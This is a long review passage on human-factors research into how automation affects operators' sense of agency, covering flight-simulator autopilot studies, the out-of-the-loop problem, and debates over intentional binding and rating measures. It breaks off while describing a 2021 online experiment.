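# Feeling in control of automated systems: effects on monitoring, trust and acceptance, and ways to restore it

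## What it means to feel in control of a machine

The sense of agency is the experience of causing and controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the outside world. Most research on it uses very simple acts, such as pressing a key, hearing a tone and reporting whether one caused it. Since about 2010, a smaller group of psychologists and engineers has studied what happens to this experience when a machine acts and a person supervises it. These supervisors include pilots, control room operators and drivers of partly automated cars. Their job is human oversight, which means monitoring an automated system with the ability and the duty to intervene when it goes wrong.

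*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in a flight simulator at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory. Volunteers followed an aircraft along a planned route on a navigation display. When a second aircraft appeared on the route, the autopilot detected the conflict, selected a new heading, set it and engaged it. A green light came on, the aircraft turned, and a little later a message reported that the conflict was resolved. Whether the volunteers controlled the turn depends on what control means.

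Actual control is the power to change what the system does, whether or not the person feels in control. The volunteers had none while the autopilot ran; they could only watch. An airline pilot in the same situation can disconnect the autopilot, so she has a good deal of actual control even when she isn't touching the controls. Her sense of agency, meaning whether she feels the turn as her own doing, is a separate matter. Responsibility also depends on other people, who may hold her responsible for a turn that she neither made nor felt she made. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, warn designers to think hard about semi-automated systems in which others hold the supervising human responsible for failures.

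A pilot's feeling of control is also distinct from her trust in the autopilot, her reliance on it and her acceptance of it. Trust is the expectation that the system will do what she needs in an uncertain situation. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot engaged or acting on the heading it displays. Trust and reliance often go together, but a pilot with too much else to do may rely on an autopilot she does not much trust, and one who trusts it completely may fly by hand to keep in practice. Acceptance is her willingness to use the system and to let its decisions stand. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that people can still fail to accept a reliable, efficient and useful system, in which case they switch it off or never hand the task over.

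The feeling of control can be mistaken. Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, distinguishes the experience of agency from the facts of who did what, and describes two kinds of error: people feel that they did something they did not do, or they do something but don't feel responsible for the outcome. As an example of the first, Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, cites a survey of New York pedestrian crossings, where most of the buttons did nothing because timers ran the lights, though hardly anyone who presses them notices. As an example of the second, Pagliari and colleagues cite work in which people felt less agency when a robot was present, although they had full control throughout.

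The experience of control includes a feeling of agency and a judgement of agency. People have the feeling while they act, without reflecting on it. The judgement is their considered answer, given afterwards, about whether they caused or controlled an outcome. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013) argue in *The experience of agency* that the judgement builds on the feeling but also draws on background beliefs, context and social norms, so the two can disagree. If something unexpected happens after a person acts alone in a room, it may not feel like her doing, yet she will conclude that it was because nobody else was there. Researchers measure the judgement by asking people about their control over the outcome. They often measure the feeling through intentional binding, the shortening of the perceived interval between a voluntary action and its effect.

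Researchers in human-computer interaction have not used such terms consistently. Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023), in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, reviewed 161 papers from 32 years of research and found "agency" and "autonomy" used interchangeably for different things, including the implicit experience of causing an outcome and a person's material influence on a situation. Few of the papers defined either word. A claim that a design "supports agency" may therefore mean that users can do more, or only that they feel they can.

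### From operator to supervisor

Automation hands part or all of a task from a person to a machine. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argued in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that it changes human activity as well as replacing it. Designers have often assumed that the machine does what the person did and everything else stays the same, which human-factors researchers call the substitution myth. The most visible change to human activity is that the operator becomes a supervisor. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) already described jobs whose holders are "given very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

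How much the human does varies, and this is usually described with a scale of levels. The scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. At level 1 of 10, the human does everything. In the middle of the scale, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the human approves. Higher up, it acts first and informs the human afterwards, and at level 10 it performs the whole task without help or direction. Parasuraman and colleagues later added a second dimension, the function being automated, because a system can be highly automated in one function and barely at all in another. They assigned separate levels to acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

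Agency research can use a simpler measure of the level of automation, which is how many of the steps of detecting, deciding, implementing and executing the machine performs. In the simulator task of Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, the machine always detected the conflict. At the lowest level, the person chose a heading, dialled it in with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. At the second level, the machine proposed the heading, and the person dialled it in and engaged it. At the third, the machine also dialled in the heading, and the person only pressed the button. At the highest level, the machine performed every step.

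The ladder counts steps, which are a poor measure of a person's power. A person who only presses the engagement button does very little work but can veto every manoeuvre, provided she can tell a bad heading from a good one in time. Pagliari and colleagues similarly suggest that the sense of control depends directly on how much control the person keeps, and only indirectly on the level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher Kaber, agree with him that such models, built on human information processing, may not describe how operators of complex systems behave. The levels are convenient for setting up experiments, but they probably should not be treated as a law about what happens in a control room.

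### The out-of-the-loop problem

People removed from direct control have difficulty noticing faults, understanding the system's state, and taking over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, after the control loop of observing, acting and observing the result. Automation thus makes supervisors less able to handle its failures, which is what they are there to do. The problem occurs even with simple automation. Pagliari and colleagues cite a study in which drivers using cruise control took significantly longer to brake in an emergency than drivers who had been controlling their speed themselves.

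Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues (2012), in *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems*, briefly set out three standard explanations. Vigilance declines when a person watches for signals that rarely come. Complacency sets in when a system is so reliable that she comes to expect no faults and checks less than she should. She also loses situation awareness, her grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, because she takes in information passively and gets different feedback than if she acted herself. A pilot who flies by hand learns the state of the aircraft partly through the flying. When automation does the flying, she has to read the same facts off a display, if the display shows them at all.

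These causes should affect monitoring quality, which is how well and how fast a supervisor tells faulty system behaviour from correct, in different ways. A supervisor who has lost vigilance misses a fault shown on the screen. A complacent supervisor may not look at the screen. A supervisor with poor situation awareness can look straight at the fault without recognising it. Poor situation awareness also underlies what pilots call automation surprises, when the aircraft does something that nobody in the cockpit anticipated.

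One long-standing proposal is to automate tasks only partially. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep the operator involved, in the hope of improving situation awareness and reducing out-of-the-loop problems. Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues accepted that vigilance, complacency and situation awareness all matter, but thought the discussion had skipped the prior question of what distinguishes a supervisor who is in control from one who is merely complacent. They suggested that the difference may be whether the supervisor still experiences herself as an agent. Assessing that suggestion requires some account of where this experience comes from.

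### How a sense of agency arises

The best-known account, the comparator model, starts with the control of bodily movement. A person forms a goal, and her motor system sends a command to the muscles. A copy of the command, the efference copy, goes to an internal model that predicts how the movement will go and what she will see, hear and feel as a result. Her brain then compares the prediction with the feedback it receives. She feels that she caused the event if the two match; otherwise it seems to come from outside.

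The model explains why people cannot tickle themselves. Blakemore and collaborators used a robotic device to transmit the movement of a person's left hand to their right palm. The touch felt more ticklish as the researchers increased its mismatch with the movement, either by delaying it by 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds or by rotating its path by 30, 60 or 90 degrees, even though the person was still making the movement.

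In Haggard's account, the internal model can represent a machine as well as an eye or a limb, so a pilot who has learned how her aircraft responds to the stick can feel that its response is her own doing. But the supervisor in the opening case sends no command, so there is no efference copy and no prediction of this kind to compare with the turn on the display. Taken alone, the comparator model implies that she should have no sense of agency over the turn.

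Haggard also sees two difficulties with how the model explains the cases it was designed for. First, when a prediction comes true, the comparison outputs zero, and it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience of having done something. Second, people sometimes work out after an event that they must have caused it, which no prediction made beforehand can explain.

Daniel Wegner, a social psychologist, built his theory of apparent mental causation on this second kind of process. In his view, people have no direct access to the causes of their actions and infer from what they can observe whether they caused them. They feel that they caused an action when three conditions hold: the thought of it came first (priority), the action fits the thought (consistency), and no other cause is apparent (exclusivity). Wegner called this feeling an illusion because he held that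 unconscious processes produce both the thought and the action. Researchers can use the three conditions without accepting that claim.

His most striking evidence comes from an experiment in which participants kept still and watched themselves in a mirror. Someone hidden behind them put her arms forward where the participants' own arms would normally appear, and made a series of gestures. Participants reported more agency over the gestures when they heard an instruction announcing each one before it came. Instructions that came after the gestures had no such effect. Because the participants' own arms stayed still, as Synofzik and colleagues observe, there was most plausibly no efference copy from which to predict anything in detail. The increase in reported agency came instead from hearing in advance what was about to happen.

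The same three conditions can be applied to the heading change. If the supervisor has already thought "turn right" when the aircraft turns right, priority and consistency hold, but exclusivity fails because the autopilot is another obvious cause, with its own indicator light. Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues report an early attempt to apply Wegner's scheme, using a video game in which players steered a partly autonomous robot around obstacles to a target. They varied the operator's share of authority (30, 50 or 70 per cent), the delay before the robot took account of a command (400 or 1,000 milliseconds) and whether the screen showed what the automation was about to do. The feeling of control depended on the share of authority and on how well the task went, but not on the delay or the display of the robot's planned actions. They call the experiment preliminary, but the result for the display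 gives some reason to doubt that information alone can restore a sense of agency.

Wegner's account also has gaps. Synofzik and colleagues object that an inference made after the event comes too late, because the nervous system has to separate self-caused from external sensations continuously, and even a tiny delay would make the visual world appear to swim whenever one moves. They add that crickets can tell their own sounds from others, presumably without inferring who made them. They think each theory describes one layer of the experience, with the comparator model fitting the feeling of agency and Wegner's inference fitting the judgement of agency.

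Both accounts concentrate on what happens during or after an action, but some of the sense of control seems to form earlier, while a person is still choosing what to do. Pagliari and colleagues review evidence that people feel more in control when an action is easy to select from among the alternatives, apparently because of a signal that arises before they know the action's effect. Researchers manipulate this ease by priming, which means showing a cue before an action or effect to make the action easier to select or the effect more expected. If selection contributes to the sense of control, then automating the decision removes part of that sense, even if the person still presses the button.

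It may also matter that supervisors decide things without moving. In *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, Kong (2026) argues that the field has tied agency too closely to movement and proposes a separate decision-level agency, the experience of forming an intention and committing to it even when no overt action follows. A supervisor who considers the autopilot's heading, judges it sound and leaves it unchanged has made a decision in this sense. A supervisor who wasn't paying attention would look the same to an observer but would not have made one. The proposal is still conceptual, and Kong notes that researchers have rarely measured this level on its own.

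### Weighing the cues

Most researchers now treat these accounts as parts of one picture. People have several cues to whether they caused something, some from inside the motor system and some from the surroundings, and they give more weight to the reliable ones. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, borrow the mathematics from research on perception. Suppose that each cue *i* yields an estimate Sᵢ of the same quantity, with variance σᵢ². The combined estimate is then the weighted sum

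S = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + wₙSₙ, with wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σₙ²).

Each cue's weight is proportional to 1/variance, and the weights add up to 1. Cues are combined because the combined estimate has a variance of 1/(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σₙ²), which is lower than that of any single cue. Moore and Fletcher prefer a Bayesian version that also includes the person's prior belief. If all the distributions are normal, the prior belief enters the sum as one more cue with its own variance.

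The numbers in this example are invented. 0 means "the machine did it" and 1 means "I did it". The supervisor makes no movement, so she can judge only from context and expectation.

| Cue | Estimate | Variance | 1/variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context: the autopilot light is on | 0.2 | 0.04 | 25 | 0.75 |
| Expectation: she had a rough idea that a right turn was due | 0.8 | 0.12 | 8.3 | 0.25 |

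Her combined estimate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, which is closer to the machine than to herself. If she then gets a preview message, which tells her what the system will do before it does it, her expectation becomes as precise as the context, with a variance of 0.04. Both weights are then 0.5, and the estimate rises to 0.50. The message gives her no more power over the aircraft, so if she cannot intervene, she still has no actual control.

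If she turns the heading wheel herself, she gains a motor cue with an estimate of 1.0 and a small variance, say 0.01. The combined estimate is then 0.84 with the original vague expectation and 0.83 with the preview message, so the message no longer increases her sense of agency. In this model, outside information matters most for people who do not act, which describes most supervisors. Moore and Fletcher cite an experiment with this pattern, in which cues presented beforehand influenced intentional binding in both active and passive movements, but more strongly in passive ones.

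The formula assumes that the cues are independent, but a supervisor's expectation surely depends in part on knowing which mode the autopilot is in. Moore and Fletcher themselves call the evidence indirect and would like to see experiments that vary the reliability of two agency cues separately, as others have done for vision and touch in judging the size of an object. Without such measurements, one can fit the weights to almost any result after the fact. In the robot game, for example, the display of intentions ought to have sharpened expectation but did not raise the feeling of control, and a defender of the model could always reply that context outweighed it.

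### The agency hypothesis

Bruno Berberian of ONERA, Valérian Chambon of the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, Patrick Haggard of University College London and their colleagues, writing in various combinations, have used these ideas to argue that automation weakens supervisors' sense of agency, which in turn harms their monitoring and their acceptance of the system's decisions. If they are right, the out-of-the-loop problem has a cause that the usual list leaves out, and designers could address it by restoring the sense of agency. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues conclude in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* that telling operators what the system is about to do might restore an appropriate sense of control and raise acceptance.

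Pagliari and colleagues give the fullest account. They expect people to attend to events they control and neglect the rest, so a supervisor without a sense of agency would monitor poorly. They also expect her to put less effort into the task, because agency supports motivation and the sense of responsibility, and to resist the system's decisions, because users want to feel in charge. Limerick and colleagues trace the idea that users want to feel in charge to an old rule of interface design, that software should support an "internal locus of control", the user's sense that the system responds to her.

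The hypothesis links automation to the sense of agency, and the sense of agency to performance. Evidence for the first link does not establish the second, and the first is not straightforward either. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, found that the sense of agency in a tracking task rose with automation and declined only when the machine's share exceeded about 90 per cent. Both 2012 papers from Berberian's group left the relation between agency and performance to future research.

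Another possibility is that automation lowers the supervisor's sense of agency and also makes faults harder to notice, because it takes away her actions and feedback. Her sense of agency and her monitoring would then decline together without either causing the other. A remedy that raised only the sense of agency would leave her as slow as before to spot a fault, but more confident that she was in charge.

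The two harms that the hypothesis predicts are also in some tension, because a complacent supervisor accepts too much and one who feels shut out accepts too little. Automation could well produce both attitudes, in different people or in one person at different times, but raising acceptance is an improvement only where it is warranted. To test the second link properly, an experimenter would have to change the feeling of agency while holding actual control and the available information fixed, and then count the faults that supervisors catch. That is hard to arrange because the most natural way to strengthen the feeling is to give people more control or more information.

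## How the feeling of control is measured

An experimenter who wants to change only a supervisor's feeling of agency needs a way to tell whether that feeling has changed. This is difficult because people hardly notice the feeling. Moore describes the experience as phenomenologically thin, meaning that someone who switches on a lamp sees the light vividly but is only dimly aware of having switched it on. Psychologists therefore either ask people about their control or look for some other change that accompanies voluntary action, most often in perceived time.

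### Rating scales

A simple way to measure the feeling of control is to ask people about it. In *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, Dewey and Knoblich (2014) had participants press keys that produced tones, then asked, "How confident do you feel that your key presses produced the tones?", with answers on a nine-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". Other researchers ask how far people agree with a statement such as "I caused the tone", on a scale from 1 to 99. Such answers are judgements of agency, even if the question contains the word "feel".

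The wording of the question matters more with automation than with keys and tones. The operator in the flight simulator only presses the button that engages a heading the machine has chosen and dialled in. She caused the turn, since the aircraft would have flown straight on without her, but she hardly controlled it, because she had no say in the heading. If her job was to check the heading first, she was perhaps entirely responsible for the turn. An experimenter who asks about causing and one who asks about controlling could therefore report different effects of the same autopilot, and both could be right. Her answer to a question about responsibility also depends on what she thinks other people will blame her for.

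Ratings also depend on the outcome. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026), a theoretical paper on how magicians steer a spectator's choice, cites experiments in which people reported much less agency when they failed to reach their goal. This complicates research on automation, because a good autopilot improves the result while taking away the task, so a rating may rise simply because the flight went well. *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation* mentions two further weaknesses, hindsight bias and demand effects, in which participants give the answer they think the experimenter wants. They can easily guess that answer when the conditions are visibly "autopilot on" and "autopilot off".

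### Intentional binding

Participants in a binding experiment report only times, so they have less opportunity to guess the right answer. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras introduced the method in 2002. Participants watched a clock hand rotating rapidly on a screen and reported its position at the moment of a key press or a tone. In baseline blocks, they only pressed the key or only heard the tone, to measure their usual error in timing each event. In the main blocks, the key press produced a tone 250 ms later, and they reported the time of either the press or the tone.

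Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues reproduce the results. Compared with the baseline, the press seemed to come 15 ms later and the tone 46 ms earlier, so the two had moved towards each other:

perceived interval = true interval − shift of the action + shift of the tone = 250 − 15 + (−46) = 189 ms.

The researchers then used transcranial magnetic stimulation, a magnetic pulse applied to the head, to make the finger twitch. The movement seemed to come 27 ms earlier than it did and the tone 31 ms later, so the perceived interval was 308 ms (250 + 27 + 31). The effect gets its name because the interval seemed shorter when people moved on purpose and longer when they did not.

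In the second form of the method, interval estimation, participants state how many milliseconds passed between the action and its effect, or hold down a key for as long as the interval seemed to last. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) compare the two forms in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*. The clock method shows whether the perceived time of the action, the effect or both shifted, but it takes a long time to administer and works poorly for complex visual tasks. Interval estimation is quick but yields only a single number. The 2012 autopilot experiment used interval estimation because a supervisor who has to watch an aircraft on a display cannot also watch a clock hand. However, *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* suggests that the clock method gives more reliable scores.

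The two forms also respond differently to delay. Binding tends to shrink with longer delays when researchers use the clock and to grow when they use interval estimates, and studies have reported binding at delays of up to 4 seconds. Binding at such long delays is useful for research on machines, which often respond slowly, but the opposite trends are odd if both methods measure the same thing. Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues suggest that the best delay depends on the task. They draw a comparison with rats, which learn to avoid a food that made them ill best when the illness follows after about as long as digestion normally takes, and less well when it follows at once.

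### What an interval estimate shows without a baseline

Suppose, in a hypothetical experiment, that a system responds 1,500 ms after a command. Participants judge the delay to be 1,200 ms when they choose the command themselves and 1,600 ms when the machine chooses it. These estimates show only that the same delay seemed 400 ms shorter when participants chose the command. They don't show that there was 300 ms of binding in the first condition and none in the second, because people misjudge intervals for many reasons unrelated to agency.

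To say anything about binding, the experimenter needs to know how long the same delay seems, in each condition, after an event that the participant did not bring about. Someone else could push her finger onto the button, for example. Binding is then the baseline estimate minus the estimate for the voluntary action. The same two judgements, 1,200 and 1,600 ms, can mean quite different things:

| Baseline, person chooses | Baseline, machine chooses | Binding, person chooses | Binding, machine chooses |
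|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 ms | 1,600 ms | 400 ms | 0 ms |
| 1,200 ms | 1,200 ms | 0 ms | −400 ms |
| 1,250 ms | 1,650 ms | 50 ms | 50 ms |

In the first row, binding occurs only when the person chooses. In the second, the person's choice does not shorten the interval, but the machine's choice lengthens it. In the third, binding is equal in both conditions, so something else, perhaps a busier screen, causes the whole 400 ms difference between them.

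In *The sense of agency in near and far space*, Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026) insist on comparing the difference between voluntary and passive presses across conditions, and they give an example of a study that did not. Mariano and collaborators had reported stronger binding when the outcome of a button press appeared close to the participant than when it appeared farther away, but they had compared the two distances separately for voluntary and passive presses. When Kong, Vernet and Farnè subtracted the passive estimates from the voluntary ones, the difference in binding between near and far was about 11 ms on a computer screen and about 1 ms on a real table top.

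Experiments on levels of automation are especially prone to this problem. As the machine takes over more steps, people move less, look at different things and wait longer, and any of these changes could affect how long a delay seems.

### The dispute over what binding measures

A baseline is useful only if it differs from the voluntary action solely in intention. Many experimenters have asked people to judge the interval between two tones as a baseline, but people doing this make no movement and feel no key under their finger. *Interplay of Agency and Ownership*, which combined binding with the illusion that a rubber hand is one's own, reported strong binding against such a baseline but warned that it might come from the combination of different senses rather than from agency. A passive movement is a better baseline, though it usually takes participants by surprise, whereas they know when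 they are about to press the key themselves.

When Kirsch, Kunde and Herbort (2019) used the clock to compare voluntary and involuntary movements whose timing participants could predict equally well, the difference in binding disappeared. However, their baseline was a single tone, and the number of events in an interval can itself affect how long it seems.

Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, therefore kept the number of events constant and used interval estimates. In one experiment, 43 participants pressed a key whenever they liked and heard a tone 150, 450 or 750 ms later. In the passive condition an experimenter sat behind the monitor and, wearing a glove, pushed the participant's finger down onto the key. In the external condition nobody pressed anything, and one tone simply followed another. Each time, a cross vanished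 from the screen shortly before the first event, so that participants could see it coming. The other experiment, also with 43 participants, took place in virtual reality, and the key switched on a light bulb. The average true delay was 450 ms in every condition, and the average estimates were as follows:

| First event | Tone experiment | Light-bulb experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participant presses the key | 287 ms | 245 ms |
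| Experimenter pushes the finger | 303 ms | 238 ms |
| External event | 336 ms | 274 ms |

Participants underestimated the delay by more than 100 ms even when they had only listened or watched, so comparing their estimates with the true delay would have shown "binding" in every condition.

Kong and colleagues assessed the differences with Bayes factors, which express how much better the data fit the hypothesis of an effect than the hypothesis of no effect. A value above 3 counts as substantial evidence for an effect, and a value below 1/3 as substantial evidence against it. Comparing voluntary with passive presses isolates intention. The factor for this comparison was 0.82 with the tone, which is inconclusive, and 0.15 with the light bulb, which is substantial evidence against an effect. For voluntary presses against external events, it was 60.6 with the tone and 3.3 with the light bulb,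 so the intervals did shrink relative to that baseline. With the light bulb, they also shrank for passive presses, with a factor of 62.8. Kong and colleagues conclude that the shrinkage comes from combining sensory information and predicting when things will happen, and that intention has no detectable additional effect.

This is strong evidence against a large effect of intention, but weaker evidence against a small one. A Bayes factor depends on the effect size the hypothesis predicts, and Kong and colleagues took their scale of 122.5 ms from the largest binding in an earlier study. In their robustness check, the light-bulb result counts substantially against binding only for scales of about 57 ms or more, so intention could still contribute 20 ms. The researchers also did not preregister the study, and they enlarged the tone sample after 24 participants had shown no difference. A technical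 error altered the timing of the external events for 12 people in that experiment, but excluding them strengthens the case against an effect of intention, as its Bayes factor falls from 0.82 to 0.22.

If intention doesn't shorten the perceived interval, the leading explanation is that people perceive one event as causing the other. Buehner and Humphreys found in 2009 that an intentional action produced no binding when it did not cause the second event, and Buehner later found binding between a mechanical cause and its effect. *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a NeuroBanter blog post, describes an experiment in which volunteers kept their hand still but saw a virtual hand press a button and felt the button touch their finger. Binding was as strong as when they pressed the button themselves.

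Toida describes a model by Tanaka (2024) that explains how a belief about causation could make an interval seem shorter. The observer has a noisy impression of the delay and an expectation about how soon effects follow their causes. She relies more on the expectation the more likely she thinks it is that one event caused the other. For example, her impression might be 500 ms and her expectation 300 ms, and she might consider both equally precise. She then estimates 400 ms if she is sure that the key press caused the tone, 500 ms if she is sure that they are unrelated, and perhaps 450 ms if she thinks both possibilities are equally likely. The calculation does not refer to the self, although having pressed the key is a good reason to believe that the press caused the tone. Tanaka's comparisons suggest that the model fits many people's estimates but not everyone's.

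The causal account poses a problem for research on supervision. When a machine takes over steps of a task, the person causes less of the outcome, so on this account her interval estimates should rise with automation whether or not she feels less in control.

Mariano and collaborators defend binding by arguing that the comparison between active and passive movements rules out other explanations, because people reliably judge the interval to be shorter after active ones. Kirsch and Kong dispute this claim, and supporting it requires passive movements that people can predict. Some evidence of this kind favours intention. Nolden and collaborators made passive presses predictable and found binding at 600 ms, though not at 250 ms, but their keys pushed the fingers upwards, which feels unlike pressing a key. When Buehner repeated the original experiment with a machine pressing the participant's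 finger down, binding was weaker than for voluntary presses but did not vanish. Intention may therefore have added something, though Buehner had not made the two kinds of press equally predictable.

Dewey and Knoblich mention a better argument for the measure, which is that binding changes with what people believe about who is acting. In *Attribution of Intentional Causation Influences the Perception of Observed Movements*, participants judged an interval to last 542 ms on average when they took a movement they were watching to be intentional, and 560 ms when they took it to be unintentional. Beliefs about intention therefore seem to affect how long an interval seems, but the effect was small and the movement was somebody else's, so the result is poor evidence that binding measures a feeling of one's own agency.

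More recent work has not settled the dispute. Kong, Vernet and Farnè reanalysed the light-bulb data separately for near and far bulbs and again found evidence against an effect of intention at both distances, but this was not an independent replication because the participants were the same. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026) reports a virtual-reality experiment that did not find binding, although participants rated their agency higher for active than for passive movements. A conference abstract, *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?*, examined individual participants' results. In a pilot study, 15 of 35 people had a mean shift opposite to the predicted direction for either the action or the outcome, as did 11 of 20 in a public dataset, even though both groups showed the usual effect on average. In October 2026, Didion and colleagues still described binding as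 a robust implicit measure of agency.

Toida seems right that nobody has disconfirmed the shift in perceived time, and that the doubt is about whether the shift is specific to intentional action or directly measures the sense of agency. Kong, Vernet and Farnè add that binding is an implicit measure because nobody asks participants about agency, which doesn't mean that it measures an implicit feeling of agency.

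### Whether ratings and binding agree

If both methods measure one experience, people who show strong binding should also tend to give high ratings. Dewey and Knoblich tested this with 78 participants, enough to detect medium-sized correlations of 0.3 or more. Participants either pressed a key to produce tones or listened to tones from a computer. In one task they reproduced delays of 200, 400 and 1,200 ms by holding down the space bar. In another they judged how loud the tones were. People often hear sounds they make themselves as slightly quieter, and this effect, called sensory attenuation, is also used as an implicit measure of agency. After each block of key presses, participants rated how confident they were that they had produced the tones.

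Binding was clear, and it was stronger at longer delays. Attenuation appeared only in people who had done the timing task first. Binding did not correlate significantly with attenuation, and neither correlated with the ratings. Dewey and Knoblich had expected strong correlations, and they concluded that some of these measures may depend on different processes.

There are more ordinary explanations for part of the result. Every key press produced a tone, so participants had little reason to rate their confidence low, and ratings that hardly vary cannot correlate strongly with anything. The baseline for binding was a pair of tones, which has the drawbacks already described. Two measures can also be uncorrelated across people and still change together when circumstances change. In the autopilot experiment, for instance, binding and ratings both fell as automation increased.

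Experiments that change the circumstances give mixed results, however. *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency* (Ma, Hommel and Chen, 2019) reports a pilot study in which ratings and binding both rose with consistency. The researchers then kept consistency at 50 per cent and varied whether participants had previously experienced 100 or 0 per cent. After a short break, ratings and binding both showed a contrast with the earlier experience. Without the break, only the effect on ratings reversed. *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency* (Moore, Middleton and colleagues, 2012) also reports that the two measures diverged, in a task where actions produced their outcomes only some of the time.

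Implicit and explicit measures also give different results for shared actions, which are closer to supervision. Dewey and Knoblich cite an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which one person started a movement and another was carried along with it. Both showed binding, but only the one who started the movement reported agency. Didion and colleagues describe a follow-up in which a computer replaced the human partner. Participants showed no binding, but they reported agency if the experimenters told them that they had caused the outcome.

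The idea that binding measures the feeling of agency and ratings measure the judgement would explain all these cases, but it would also explain any other pattern of results. If ratings fall and binding doesn't change, one can say that the judgement changed and the feeling didn't, and the opposite result can be explained the same way. Testing the idea would require independent evidence that binding follows the feeling, and researchers dispute whether it does.

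A study that uses only ratings can show that people judged themselves to have more or less agency, as defined by the question they answered. Readers should check whether performance also differed between two levels of automation before treating a difference in ratings as a difference in control. A study that uses only binding can show that the interval between action and outcome seemed shorter. If it includes a passive baseline that participants could predict equally well, it can also show that acting voluntarily made a difference, but linking that difference to a feeling of agency is still an assumption. If a study uses both measures and they change together, the evidence for a real change in the sense of agency is stronger, though a change in perceived causation could still produce both results. If the measures disagree, it is safest to report people's judgments of control and their perception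 of time as separate findings.

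## How the degree of automation changes the feeling

In a flight simulator, Berberian and colleagues let the autopilot take over the steps of a heading change one by one, and the volunteers' sense of agency declined with each step it took over. Several later experiments also found a decline, though not always a gradual one. In other experiments, people felt more in control when a computer helped them, even though it ignored some of their commands.

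### A decline at every step

The thirteen volunteers came from ONERA and had no particular expertise in flying. Each completed four blocks of nine trials, one block for each level of automation, in random order. The message reporting success or failure came 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms after the new heading was engaged. The volunteers had been told that this delay could be anything from 1 to 2,999 ms, and they estimated it on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. After each block, they rated how strongly they felt that they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 (no causal involvement) to 3 (strong causal involvement).

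The more steps the machine performed, the longer the same delays seemed to the volunteers (F(3,36) = 26.2, p < 0.01) and the less they said they had caused the manoeuvre (F(3,36) = 46.2, p < 0.01). Both effects are large for a psychology experiment. Partial eta squared, the share of variance that the level of automation explains once other known sources are set aside, was 0.69 for the delay estimates and 0.79 for the ratings.

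At three of the four levels, the volunteers finished by pressing the same button and then judged the delay that followed. The delay seemed longer when the machine had chosen the heading, and longer still when the machine had also dialled the heading in, so what happened before the press affected how long the delay seemed. Berberian and colleagues concluded that choosing and planning an action contribute to the sense of agency, in addition to any comparison between the expected and actual results.

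The experiment tested only thirteen people, and each gave only three estimates for every combination of level and delay. But the effects were so large and consistent that the decline is probably not a fluke. The results are weaker evidence about trained pilots, who know how an aircraft responds and are used to an autopilot.

At the fully automatic level, the volunteers pressed nothing. They judged the time from a green light and a sound to the message, so the interval did not begin with an action of their own. This might have made their estimates longer, however much in charge they felt. The result does not depend on this level, because the three levels with a button press also differed from one another. But no level had a passive baseline, and volunteers who had just turned the scroll wheel were busy until the press, while those who only pressed the button had been watching. That difference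 alone could have changed how long the delay seemed.

Each volunteer gave only one rating at each level of automation. The question also had a correct answer, since the volunteers caused less of the manoeuvre as automation increased. Berberian and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings matched the facts, but point out that people often misjudge their agency when it is ambiguous. In their review *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) add that people who notice several experimental conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if their sense of agency is the same in all of them. The volunteers may well have done this, since they rated four obviously different conditions on a scale with four whole numbers.

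Automation had no significant effect on the estimates at the shortest delay, 750 ms. Berberian and colleagues' idea that the best delay depends on the task could explain this, but a simpler possibility is that the effect grows in proportion to the delay. If full automation made every delay seem 20 per cent longer (an invented figure), it would add 450 ms to the longest delay but only 150 ms to the shortest. Three estimates per person could easily be too few to detect the smaller difference, particularly as the researchers used a significance threshold of 0.01 instead of the more usual 0.05.

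They also correlated each volunteer's estimates with her ratings across the four levels. The mean correlation was −0.84, which they took as support for using binding as a measure of agency. However, each correlation used only four pairs of numbers, and both measures changed with automation. If a volunteer's ratings fall in three equal steps and her estimates rise at every level, by any amounts, the correlation has to be −0.77 or stronger. A mean of −0.84 therefore adds little to the finding that both measures changed. It does not show that, at a given level of automation, the people who felt least responsible also found the delay longest.

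### Prompts, workload and a helpful mouse pointer

A much larger experiment with a much simpler task gives the same order of results. Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, recruited 180 people, most of them about 20 years old, through a university mailing list and tested them online. A tone followed a key press after 1,250 to 2,250 ms, and participants reproduced the delay by pressing the space bar twice. One group pressed the key whenever they liked, another waited for the computer to alert them before pressing it, and for a third group the computer triggered the tone by itself.

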